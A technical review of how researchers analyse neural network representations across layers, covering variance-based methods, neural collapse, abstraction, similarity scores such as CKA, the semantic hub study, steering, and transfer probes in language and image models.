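| Transformer, strings of brackets | Maximum nesting depth has the largest share | Type of the first bracket has the largest share |
| Transformer, English sentences | Sentence structure has the largest share | Identities of the nouns have the largest shares |
| Plain convolutional network, one object | Strong lead for colour | Smaller lead for colour |
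| ResNet, one object | Strong lead for shape | Smaller lead for shape |
| Both image networks, three objects | Properties of one object ahead of relations between the others | Shares nearly even |

In the bracket network, nesting depth has the largest share of the variance at the end of the encoder, but the type of the first bracket overtakes it near the output. The network still outputs nesting depth as one of its answers. A researcher who measured the variance without knowing the network's task might reasonably infer that it had discarded nesting depth or merged it with something else. The network's answers were not always correct, but a feature did not clearly have more variance in the runs where the network reported it more accurately.

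Lampinen and colleagues measured the encoder and decoder differently. For the encoder, they joined the vectors of all the tokens. For the decoder, they measured each feature at the position where the network outputs it, so the shares for different features come from different representations. This difference could explain some of the shift.

The image networks are easier to compare because each layer has a single representation that is used for all the answers. In the plain convolutional network, colour still had the largest share, but its lead shrank between the pooling layer and the penultimate layer. The more even shares do not by themselves show that the network had blended colour, texture and shape, because the shares would also even out if colour's amplitude shrank while the features stayed as separate as before.

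So a change in variance share from one layer to the next is not good evidence that a network has merged or lost information, nor is it evidence against merging. Lampinen and colleagues ran their steering check on a fully connected network, not on these image networks, and a network can answer separate questions accurately even if the layers before its outputs code the information jointly.

### Exceptions

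The preference for easy features isn't universal. In ResNets, which add each block's output to a running sum as transformers do, shape accounted for the most variance in representations of images of a single object, although the networks learned colour first and shape last. Colour accounted for the most variance only briefly, early in training. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the running sum may favour features that require combining information over a large area. That would also fit the results for the encoders, where features involving more of the input tended to have larger shares of the variance. But adding a running sum to the fully connected networks did not reverse their preference for easy features.

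The ResNets favoured shape when the images contained one object, but favoured colour and texture over shape when they contained three. In follow-up experiments, the main cause of this reversal was the extra objects, which the network had to ignore. Reducing the number of categories for each property from ten to two weakened the preference for shape but did not reverse it.

Training choices also affect which feature dominates. With dropout, several common optimisers, such as Adam, produced a slight bias toward the hard feature, but only once training had fully converged. Before that, the easy feature dominated, even after the network had become quite accurate on the hard one. With plain gradient descent, the easy feature dominated throughout. Transformers trained on the letter-sequence tasks had similar biases at every dropout rate.

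These networks were tiny by current standards, and their tasks were artificial. Lampinen and colleagues cite *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) as compatible evidence from ResNets trained on ImageNet. Simpler features also tend to appear earlier in training in those networks, but they tended to matter more to the networks' decisions as well. Features do not have equal roles in ordinary training, so a feature's large variance may partly reflect real importance.

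### Variance as a stand-in for importance

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) argue that many methods treat variance as a proxy for importance, giving the most weight to whatever varies most. Principal component analysis does this openly, while regression onto a layer's activations and similarity scores (covered in a later section) do it less obviously. The team worries about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that produce strong signals and neglect others that matter just as much to behaviour.

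One objection is that "bias" is the wrong word for the differences in variance, because they come from real differences between features and have real effects. Lampinen and colleagues sympathize with this objection, and their earlier experiments support it. They trained new classifiers on the trained networks' representations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied more on the easy one. A similar preference might build up inside a deep network, since its later layers also learn from the representations below them. But they reply that the differences bias researchers' conclusions, whatever one calls them.

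They also concede that representational analysis gives partial understanding. In the network with two outputs, the easy feature controls one of them, so a researcher who finds it has learned something true but would be wrong to assume it is the only feature there.

A method that ignored variance and weighted every dimension equally would mostly measure noise, because with only two outputs, all but two dimensions of the penultimate layer are irrelevant to behaviour. Interventions are better evidence that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on by first looking for strong signals. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking whether the known features account for all of it. In their small network, this check would quickly show that the easy feature can't explain the hard output.

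The mismatch between variance and function can be even larger in pretrained language models. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, studied six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions carry 90% of the variance, yet replacing the values along them with their average did not worsen the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, which hold about 99% of it, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 29 to 269. Pushing the representation along one of the top eight variance directions changed the output only about a fifth as much as an equally large push in a random direction.

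These directions appear to be the coordinates with massive activations. They differ from the easy feature in the small networks, which controls an output, but they lead to the same mistake when a researcher compares layers. Variance collapsed onto one or two directions in the last layers of GPT-2, in the middle layer of the Qwen models, and nowhere in Pythia. Yet all six models needed 70% to 90% of the final layer's dimensions to keep perplexity within 5% of normal. In the middle layer of a small Qwen model, one direction carried 90% of the variance, which made the layer look extremely compact, but the later layers needed about 256 of its 896 dimensions to work almost normally.

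Variance is a better guide where it does not collapse. For Pythia, Quemy kept either 32 directions chosen by variance or 32 chosen by their effect on the output scores, and got similar perplexities of 276 and 285. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a much larger mismatch in Mistral, another language model, where the 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best linked a middle block's output to the last block's.

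Lampinen and colleagues warned that sparse autoencoders might neglect important features for the same reason, since their training rewards them for reconstructing whatever has the most variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a related problem in five language models with very uneven variance. When the researchers retrained the autoencoders from different random starting points, only 5–11% of the 50 most important features reappeared on average, compared with 47–63% of all features. Removing the first principal component from the input raised the figure for the top 50 to 73–99.5%.

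### Computing on encrypted data

Even a method that corrected perfectly for variance could miss a feature whose format is hard to decode. As an extreme case, Lampinen and colleagues discuss homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version for addition hides the numbers 3 and 4 by adding a secret key to each, say 17 and 40, and keeping only the last two digits of any result. This gives 20 and 44. Anyone can add these to get 64, and someone who knows the keys can subtract their sum, 57, to recover the answer, 7. If the keys are new and random each time, no one can infer anything about the answer from 64 alone.

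Fully homomorphic encryption schemes can carry out any computation made of additions and multiplications on encrypted data. Each step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to the value the ordinary computation would have at that step. An ordinary probe trained on every step would stay at chance until the final decryption, so its curve would suggest that the answer appeared all at once, even though the earlier steps had been computing it. Each feature could also contribute separately to the decrypted result without leaving any visible trace in the encrypted one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore question whether studying representations alone can ever show how a system combines its parts.

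The example shows only that such a dissociation is possible. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and the paper suggests that practical limits like this may push brains and neural networks towards simpler formats.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed how much freedom remains in a much more ordinary system, a network with two linear layers. Its hidden representation is h = W₁x and its output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation to Qh but leaves the output as it was:

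W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

If Q makes colour ten times larger, Q⁻¹ makes the output weights for colour ten times smaller. Colour's share of the variance then rises, but the network computes the same function. Braun and colleagues illustrated this by choosing weights that arranged the hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers.

The freedom largely disappears if the weights must also be as small as possible, measured by the sum of their squares. The training data then determine the hidden representations except for rotations and reflections, which don't change any feature's variance share. Braun and colleagues also proved that making a network robust to noise in its weights forces it into such a solution, while making it robust to noise in its inputs does not. A feature's variance share therefore depends on both the task and which of the many equally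 accurate solutions training selects.

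## Theory of what training does to deeper layers

Theorists have studied which of the many possible hidden representations training tends to produce. Two of their answers are neural collapse, in which the examples of a class have nearly the same representation, and abstraction, in which changing a feature such as shape moves the representation in the same direction whatever the object's colour.

### Neural collapse

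In 2020, Papyan and colleagues studied image classifiers trained until the loss was close to zero. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) summarises the 2020 findings about the last layer before the output. The examples of each class converge on their class mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the output weights for each class line up with its mean. Three class means are 120 degrees apart, and four form the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

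The usual measure of the gathering is a ratio of variances:

NC1 = (average squared distance from an example to its class mean) / (average squared distance from a class mean to the overall mean)

Suppose a network has to report only the colour of the four stimuli in the earlier grid. Each class then contains a square and a circle, so shape varies within the class.

| Colour amplitude | Shape amplitude | Within-class variance | Between-class variance | Ratio |
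|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth row is the stretched grid, from which a linear probe can still read shape. The layer has lost the information about shape only in the last row. Training brings the ratio close to zero without reaching it, so a low ratio shows that shape has become small relative to colour, not that it is gone.

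Researchers have sometimes tested whether class means are evenly spread by checking that the average cosine between them is −1/(K−1), where K is the number of classes. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that this test is uninformative. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the class means add up to zero, and if they all have the same length, their average cosine must be −1/(K−1) however they are arranged. For example, the four corners of the flat grid have an average cosine of −1/3, the same as a regular tetrahedron. Testing for even spread requires measuring how much the individual cosines differ.

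### Collapse before the last layer

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for collapse in earlier layers. At each layer, they assigned each training image to the class with the nearest mean. In convolutional networks with eight or more hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10, this rule was almost 100% accurate from the eighth layer onwards. They called the first layer where its error fell below a chosen threshold the effective depth, and found that it hardly changed as they added layers. This resembles the tunnel effect, which Masarczyk and colleagues described a year later.

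High nearest-mean accuracy is a much weaker condition than a low variance ratio. In the first row of the table, the ratio is 1, but the nearest-mean rule makes no mistakes because each stimulus is 1 unit from its own class mean and about 2.2 from the other. The experiment therefore shows that classes separate early, but gives less evidence about how tightly the stimuli in each class cluster.

Galanti and colleagues also trained networks on partly random labels. On handwritten digits, making 2% of the labels random moved the effective depth from layer 5 to layer 10, using a threshold of 1% error. The last hidden layer still separated the training classes perfectly, so this separation can reflect memorised labels as well as features the examples share.

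### Proofs and a counterexample

Most proofs of neural collapse use the unconstrained features model, which ignores the input and lets training place each example's representation anywhere. With a single layer of weights after the representations, collapse is the best solution. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) showed that with more layers and a penalty on large weights, collapse is generally no longer optimal, because arrangements with fewer directions have a lower total loss. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extended the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and argued that collapse remains common because it is more prevalent in the loss landscape than the alternatives.

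Even without a penalty, depth alone can stop collapse from being the best solution. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, proved that this happens with two weight matrices and at least six classes, or with three or more matrices and at least four classes. Collapse remains a local optimum, so training can still end there.

The reason is that a product of matrices keeps more of its size when each matrix uses fewer directions. Suppose every matrix has a total squared size of 1, spread evenly over r directions. After L weight matrices, the outputs have size

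r^(−L/2)

With ten classes, evenly spread means need nine directions. For L = 4, the size is 9⁻² = 0.012. If the means lie on a circle instead, they need only two directions, and the size is 2⁻² = 0.25. Neighbouring means are then only 36 degrees apart, but the larger size more than compensates. The smallest gap between the correct class's score and a wrong one is 0.0068 on the circle, compared with 0.0041 for evenly spread means. Each class still gathers at a single point on the circle, but the even spread across nine directions is lost.

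Garrod and colleagues saw the same tendency when they put fully connected layers on top of a ResNet-20. Adding more of these layers lowered the effective rank of the average outputs for each class, while making them wider generally raised it. The lower rank was a side effect of how sizes multiply, and it tended to go with worse accuracy on new images.

They suggest that collapse is common in practice because most modern networks have residual connections, the running sum that ResNets and transformers use. The 2025 proof by Súkeník and colleagues supports this. It shows that when ResNets and transformers are trained from the actual inputs with a penalty on large weights, their best solutions are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation gets tighter as the network gets deeper.

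Residual networks can rearrange their inputs with almost no penalty on squared weights by doing so in many small steps. To multiply a number by eᵃ over L blocks, each block can add about a/L times its input. The penalty is then proportional to L × (a/L)² = a²/L, which approaches zero as L grows. The blocks can therefore move every example to the position that works best for the output layer, and the arrangement that works best is a collapsed one. The proof applies directly to blocks with one linear layer in the feed-forward part. Most transformers have two, and the proof covers them only if the penalty on all but the last layer shrinks as the network gets deeper.

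Súkeník and colleagues also trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks on images and film reviews, and deeper networks showed tighter collapse at the last layer. These results compare the last layers of different networks, not successive layers of one network. The proof does extend to any fixed number of final layers, but it is still unknown whether collapse reaches a fixed fraction of a network's layers, such as the last tenth.

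### Abstraction

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied whether a feature keeps the same direction in different contexts. They measure the direction of shape once on red items and once on blue ones:

u_red = mean of red squares − mean of red circles

u_blue = mean of blue squares − mean of blue circles

The abstraction score α is the cosine between u_red and u_blue. It is 1 on the grid. On the crossed grid, it is 0 for shape, and the equivalent score for colour is −1.

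A high abstraction score indicates a kind of shared code that lets a probe transfer between contexts. Suppose colour is the context, a probe learns shape from red items only, and the blue squares and circles are four standard deviations apart. Under Yang and colleagues' approximation, the probe misclassifies about 2% of blue items if α is 1, 16% if α is 0.5, and half of them if α is 0.

The minimal model is a linear network with one hidden layer. Its inputs and targets both depend on two binary features, such as colour (red or blue) and shape (square or circle), plus noise, and the four combinations are equally common. The network minimises squared error with a penalty on the output weights. Two further assumptions make the equations solvable. The first is that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer, as if they learned much faster than the other weights. The second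 is that the similarities between examples stay the same if red is swapped with blue, or squares with circles.

Under these assumptions, the class means split into perpendicular parts for shape, colour and their interaction, meaning whatever depends on the particular combination. The interaction part adds to the shape direction for red items and subtracts from it for blue ones. If λ_S and λ_SC are the squared sizes of the shape and interaction parts, then

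α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = λ_SC / λ_S

In this formula, abstraction also depends on feature scale. If shape's amplitude grows from 1 to 3 while the interaction part's stays at 1, α rises from 0 to 0.8, even though the layer has removed nothing.

### Why depth and initial weights matter

At the end of training, the hidden layer's ν is the geometric mean of the values for the inputs and the targets:

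ν_end = √(ν_inputs × ν_targets)

For deeper networks, Yang and colleagues assume that all layers contribute equally to amplifying each part. ν then changes by the same factor at each step from the inputs to the targets. With three hidden layers, an input value of 0.5 and a target value of 0.02, that factor is about 0.45.

| | Inputs | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
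| ν | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.02 |
| α | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Abstraction rises from layer to layer and with the total number of layers. For example, a network with a single hidden layer would end at 0.82 instead of 0.91. Both trends depend on the targets being more abstract than the inputs. If the targets are less abstract, deeper layers become less abstract under the same formula.

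The scale of the initial weights affects α's peak during training, but not its final value. While the parts are small, each grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. In the example, the interaction grows at 0.5 × 0.02 = 1% of the rate for shape. While shape grows a hundredfold, the interaction grows by only about 5%, so α comes close to 1. Later, shape's growth slows and the interaction partly catches up, which brings α down to its final value. Large initial weights shorten the exponential phase, so α peaks lower. With very small initial weights, α can stay near 1 for so long that this appears to be its final value.

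Yang and colleagues checked these predictions on small ResNets, using pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres that varied in size, orientation and background. They trained each configuration from 20 random starting points. The test of initial weights used 1,000 images per class, and the two tests of depth used 100. The highest α in the last layer fell as the initial scale increased. The final α rose with depth, both between networks of two to eight blocks and across the layers of the eight-block network. These results match the predictions only in the direction of the trends, since the exact solutions don't apply to networks with nonlinear steps.

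For very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, they proved that two common kinds of nonlinearity never raise a positive α and usually lower it. They then replaced the nonlinear step in the last feed-forward part of Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, with a linear one. The average α for 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and probe accuracy on new word pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. The effect is small but in the predicted direction, so part of a difference in α between layers can come from where in a block the researcher measures it.

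### Collapse can undo abstraction

Whether collapse and abstraction go together depends on the labels. If the network has to report colour and shape separately, the examples of each combination can gather at one corner of the grid, giving full within-class collapse and an α of 1. If it has to report only colour, collapse shrinks the differences between shapes towards zero. If each combination has its own label, the four means form a regular tetrahedron. Its opposite edges are perpendicular, so the shape direction for red items is perpendicular to the one for blue items, and α is 0.

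*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reports this last case in small transformers. Their artificial language had two colours and four shapes, and each of the eight combinations had its own label. After 30 passes through the data, combinations that shared a colour or shape had similar representations in the last layer, though nothing in the labels linked them. By 10,000 passes, this similarity had weakened and the combinations had moved towards equal separation. Larger models showed both phases more strongly. This label-driven separation was generally strongest near the output, while the shared features could remain visible in earlier layers.

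The theory of abstraction predicts the same trend. With one label per combination, the targets' shape and interaction parts are equally large, so the targets have an α of 0. If the inputs are more abstract than the targets, deeper layers should end up less abstract than the inputs.

Neither a low variance ratio nor a high α is evidence of joint coding. The ratio ignores how the class means are arranged, and perfect abstraction in the minimal model rules out any interaction part. The tetrahedron does have an interaction part, but it comes from giving every combination its own label. Showing that colour and form are coded interactively requires testing for the interaction itself.

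### Next-token prediction

The collapse proofs assume supervised classification, in which identical inputs always have the same label. In language pretraining, the same words can have several continuations, and Súkeník and colleagues do not expect collapse there. Zhao and colleagues note that long contexts almost never repeat, so each one effectively has a single label. But their models saw the same examples thousands of times, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens when a model sees mostly fresh text, as large language models do.

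Abrahao treated the next token as the class and found nothing close to collapse in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. In a layer near the output, differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79–91% of the variance in every model except one with unusual geometry, where they made up 69%. In the smallest Pythia model, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 4.7. Broad categories of tokens accounted for only 4–12% of the variance in all but one model.

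Some of this spread is unavoidable. The output scores are a linear function of the representation, so a model can change its preference between two words only by moving the representation. For a category of two words, Abrahao proved that

spread ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R²

where the spread is the average squared distance from the category's mean, q is the first word's average probability within the pair, I is the information that the context gives the model about which word comes next, and R is the maximum length of the difference between the two words' output weights. The equivalent for larger categories is still a conjecture.

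The measurements only partly support Abrahao's view that within-class variance is stored context. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping, the spread between the average representations of a category's tokens was larger where context mattered more. But the total variance within a category, which accounts for most of the variance, showed no consistent relationship with context. The measurements come from a single layer of each model, so they do not show how the shares of variance change with depth.

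On abstraction, Yang and colleagues point out that the next token is a sample from a distribution, so the targets' interaction part may be large. Abstraction can still rise above its final value during training if the inputs' interaction part is small enough. But without an estimate of ν for the targets in real text, the theory cannot predict whether a language model's deeper layers should be more or less abstract.

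## Comparing how layers represent the same content in different forms

The abstraction score compares the direction of one feature, such as shape, in two contexts. Researchers also compare whole inputs to see whether a layer represents an English sentence the same way as its Chinese translation, or a photograph the same way as its caption. If it does, the layer has a shared code for both forms.

Representing content "in the same way" can mean that the two forms have the same arrangement, so that contents close together in one form are also close together in the other. It can also mean, more strongly, that each content lands at roughly the same point in both forms. The earlier layer that used two numbers for pictures and two others for phrases fits only the weaker meaning. The four pictures form a square and so do the four phrases, with the stimuli at matching corners, but the vector for the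 picture of a red square is at right angles to the vector for the words "red square".

### Comparing arrangements

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares how inputs are arranged relative to one another in two representations. A researcher presents the same inputs to two layers, or the same contents in two forms to one layer. The researcher then tabulates how dissimilar every pair of inputs is for each layer or form, and correlates the two tables. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) defines dissimilarity as one minus the correlation between two inputs' activations.

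Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a related score, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table with a row for each input and a column for each number in the first representation, and let Y be the same for the second. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the dot products between inputs. CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables of similarities, and it runs from 0 to 1. Kernel CKA replaces the dot products with another measure of similarity, which can give more weight to near neighbours.

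*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out that linear CKA stays the same when a layer's activations are rotated or all multiplied by the same constant. It does change when some directions are stretched more than others.

| First representation | Second representation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, using two numbers | Phrases, using two other numbers | 1 |
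| Grid | Stretched grid | 0.71 |
| Grid | Crossed grid | 0.5 |
| Stretched grid | A layer with colour only | 1.00 |
| Stretched grid | A grid stretched along shape instead | 0.02 |

The two stretched grids in the last row contain the same two features but score 0.02 because a different feature dominates each grid. In the row above, one layer contains shape and the other doesn't, yet their score rounds to 1.

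A separate problem is that small samples inflate the score. Suppose each of 100 inputs has 4,096 random numbers in one layer and 4,096 unrelated random numbers in another. The formula gives about 0.98, because with so many dimensions every input is about equally dissimilar to every other in both layers. The inflation is greater in layers that spread their variance over more directions, so it can create a false trend with depth. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a corrected estimator that gives a score near zero when the agreement is no better than chance.

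Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021), report that common similarity measures disagree even on the basic question of whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

### Similarity in networks with known features

Hermann and Lampinen found that similarity scores can be a poor guide to whether two networks compute the same thing. They trained image networks to classify objects by shape, texture or colour, and compared them using representational similarity analysis. Pairs of networks trained on shape scored 0.62 on average, the same as pairs of untrained networks, while pairs trained on texture, a harder task, scored 0.41. Networks trained on one task also resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on a different task.

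They then compared small networks trained on an easy feature, a hard feature or both. The networks that computed both closely resembled those that computed only the easy one, much as the stretched grid resembles the layer with colour only.

In later experiments, Lampinen and colleagues compared networks that each computed two features. Two networks that computed the same hard features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. The pattern was similar whether they measured dissimilarity by Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to variance, or by cosine. In their paper on neuroscience, they note that this pattern can occur even when the easy features come from the same input bits as the hard ones. They attribute it partly to there being many ways to compute a hard feature.

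These scores describe the geometry correctly, but they are weak evidence about shared computation. The same problem affects comparisons between forms. If deeper layers encode sentence length more strongly, the arrangements of English and Chinese sentences will look more alike with depth, because long sentences usually have long translations. The score would rise even if the layers represented the sentences' meanings no more similarly.

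Outsized coordinates can have the same effect if their values vary. Suppose two representations each have 100 directions. In 99 of them, the variance is 1 and the two representations are unrelated. If the remaining direction is the same in both and has a variance of 900, their linear CKA is above 0.999 with unlimited data.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) found that separately trained image classifiers agree less in deeper layers, whereas they should agree more if deeper layers approached one universal code. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting points, fitted a mapping at each layer from one network's activations to the other's, and measured the correlation between the mapped and actual activations. They tried mappings that allowed any linear change, only rotations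 and reflections, or only a reordering of the units. All three correlations were highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth. Rotations and reflections did almost as well as unrestricted linear mappings, so the two networks' activations had similar arrangements that differed mostly in orientation.

Kapoor and colleagues then tested ImageNet classifiers on 17 sets of unfamiliar images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The early layers stayed about as well aligned as on ordinary photographs, while the deeper layers diverged. Alignment in the deeper layers was also higher on image sets that the networks classified more accurately, but this relationship was minimal in the early layers.

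Training on the task explains little of the early layers' alignment. Those layers compute nearly linear functions of the image even before training, so they already align well between two untrained networks. In the rest of the network, most of the alignment appeared during the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy stopped improving. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their measures might miss later changes. They also used only the centre position of each layer's feature maps, which may understate the alignment.

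The study is good evidence against a universal code in the deepest layers of these classifiers. It provides less evidence about shared codes within one network, because each network could represent photographs of dogs the same way it represents sketches of them, even if the two networks use different codes.

### The semantic hub study

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, looked for a shared representation within single models. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which one brain region combines information from separate regions for sight, hearing and so on. Wu and colleagues proposed that language models have a similar hub in their intermediate layers, organised around the language that dominates their training data.

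Their first test used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations. At each layer, they took the vector of each sentence's last token and calculated the cosine similarity between each English sentence and its translation. They then subtracted the average similarity between sentences that were not translations of each other. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 (trained mostly on English), Baichuan 2 (trained mostly on Chinese), and BLOOM (trained on a more even mixture). In all four models, translations were closer than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

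Subtracting the baseline is necessary because all the vectors in a layer may share a large offset. Suppose two unrelated sentences have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and two translations have vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5. If the layer adds the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to all of them, the cosines become 0.9 and 0.95. The gap still shows that translations are closer, but it has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.05. A gap that peaks in the middle layers could therefore partly reflect a smaller offset there. Subtracting the layer's average vector before taking the cosines would remove this effect.

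Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other kinds of content:

| Forms compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Sums in numerals and in English words | Different sums with the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", were closer than sums with different values |
| English sentences and logical formulas for their meaning | A sentence was closer to its own formula than to one with two people's names swapped, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance |
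| Images and captions | Matching pairs were closer than mismatched ones in two vision-language models |
| Sounds and text labels | Matching pairs were closer in the intermediate layers of an audio-language model |

In the comparison with swapped names, both formulas contain the same words, so a model that only averaged word meanings would place them equally close to the sentence. A common offset cannot explain the result either, because it would affect both formulas equally.

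The second test used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer:

p = softmax(Oh)

Here h is the layer's vector and O is the table of output weights, with one row per token. The result shows which tokens the vector points towards at that depth. Wu and colleagues gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia texts and compared the probability of the actual next Chinese token with that of its English translation. In the early layers, neither was more probable than chance. From layer 17 until layer 31, the English token was considerably more probable, and the Chinese token overtook it only at the very end. In Baichuan 2 the pattern was reversed, with Chinese more prominent in the intermediate layers when the input was English. BLOOM had no clearly dominant language in its intermediate layers, but its representations of translations were still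 close together, so a shared code does not require a dominant language.

### Steering other forms through English

Closeness alone does not show that a model uses the shared code, so Wu and colleagues tested whether directions taken from English could steer how Llama 3 continues Spanish and Chinese texts. They subtracted the model's intermediate representation of "Bad" from that of "Good" and added a multiple of the difference at the same layer to make the continuations more positive. They reversed the direction to make them more negative. The English direction worked about as well as one from the text's own language.

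In an arithmetic test, researchers added the difference between the representations of "two" and "three" to the representation of the plus sign in expressions such as "4=1+". A case counted as a success only if the model wrote "2" and then corrected the sum, as in "4=1+2+1", because simply raising the score for "2" might produce "4=1+2". With the added difference at its best strength, the model succeeded in more than 90% of 846 cases.

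| Form | Change based on English words | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | Push a call to the "range" function from one argument towards two, using "start" minus "end" | 67% of 159 calls |
| Images with two colours | Replace one colour's representation with a direction for a third colour | Over 80% of 48 cases |

In the image test, the model had to name both the new colour and the untouched one. A general bias towards the new colour's name would have affected both answers.

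For languages and arithmetic, the directions came from intermediate layers rather than from output weights. Otherwise the steering might have worked only because the output weights for "good" and "bad" differ in much the same way as those for their Spanish equivalents. The experiments are strong evidence that some directions have similar effects in different forms. However, the whole representation cannot be shared, because Llama 3 produces Chinese for a Chinese text, so its middle layers must still contain the language of the input.

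These results extend Wendler and colleagues' finding about languages to other kinds of content. The shared region lies in the middle of these models, so representations do not always become more unified with depth.

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, found a related pattern in iGPT, which predicts the next pixel of an image. An image's nearest neighbours tended to show similar things in the middle layers, but this grouping by meaning disappeared in the late layers. In two classifiers and in DINOv2, which learns without labels, the neighbours of a dog photograph instead became more consistently dogs towards the last layers. The evidence about meaning comes partly from inspecting examples and partly from only 50 labelled images. But it fits the explanation that the last layers suit the training task, since predicting a pixel requires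 local detail and naming an object does not.

### Probes trained on one form and tested on another

A transfer probe tests for the stronger kind of shared code. Researchers train the probe on one form of the content and test it on another without retraining. It succeeds only if the same boundary separates the values of a feature in both forms.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used transfer probes to study abstract rules expressed in two vocabularies with no words in common. The rule ABBA, for example, might appear as "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. Each input contained two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of a third example, and the probe had to identify which of six rules the input followed. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on each vocabulary, tested it on the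 other, and averaged the two accuracies.

They probed the update that each layer adds to the residual stream:

update = stream after the layer − stream before it

A probe on a layer's update shows what that layer itself contributes, whereas a probe on the accumulated stream also picks up what earlier layers contributed. The layer's contribution may partly repeat information already in the stream.

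Transfer accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where CKA similarity between the two vocabularies also rose. As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained a second probe to identify the last visible word, and its accuracy fell in the same layers. They found the same general pattern in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and concluded that the middle layers turn information about particular words into reusable rules.

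The transfer result is the strongest part of this evidence, since memorised words cannot help the probe on a new vocabulary. But the probe could beat the chance level of 17% without identifying the complete rule. The three visible words follow the pattern AAB, ABA or ABB, and each pattern fits two of the six rules, so a probe that detected only which of those words repeat could score 50%.

The fall in word identity is harder to interpret. If the stream already contains the word's identity, a middle layer's update can lack that information while the stream keeps it. The size of the updates may also affect the result, because Zhang and colleagues used a penalised classifier and describe no rescaling. Some of the alignment in the CKA comparison could reflect rule length, because half of the rules had three symbols and half had four. The probing test excluded this explanation by using six rules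 of equal length.

Zhang and colleagues also found a lower intrinsic dimension in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues had found a peak in several language models. But Cheng and colleagues took one vector from each of thousands of texts, while Zhang and colleagues took up to 30 successive vectors from each of 50 mathematics problems. The lower dimension may be specific to reasoning or to this way of sampling, so it is weak evidence that shared codes generally make a layer more compact.

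### Subtracting one category from another

Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, tested for shared information by trying to remove it. They trained a probe to label parts of speech and calculated the average vector of each category, such as verbs. They then subtracted one category's average from the vectors of words in another category and ran the same probe again. If the two categories were encoded in separate directions, the subtraction should barely change the probe's results on those words.

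In RoBERTa, subtracting the average representation of auxiliaries ("has" in "has done") reduced accuracy on verbs by 53%, while subtracting that of verbs reduced accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11%. Subtracting the average representation of determiners ("the") reduced accuracy on nouns by 2%. Categories can share a direction even in an additive code, so this overlap is not evidence of joint encoding, although Starace and colleagues call it that.

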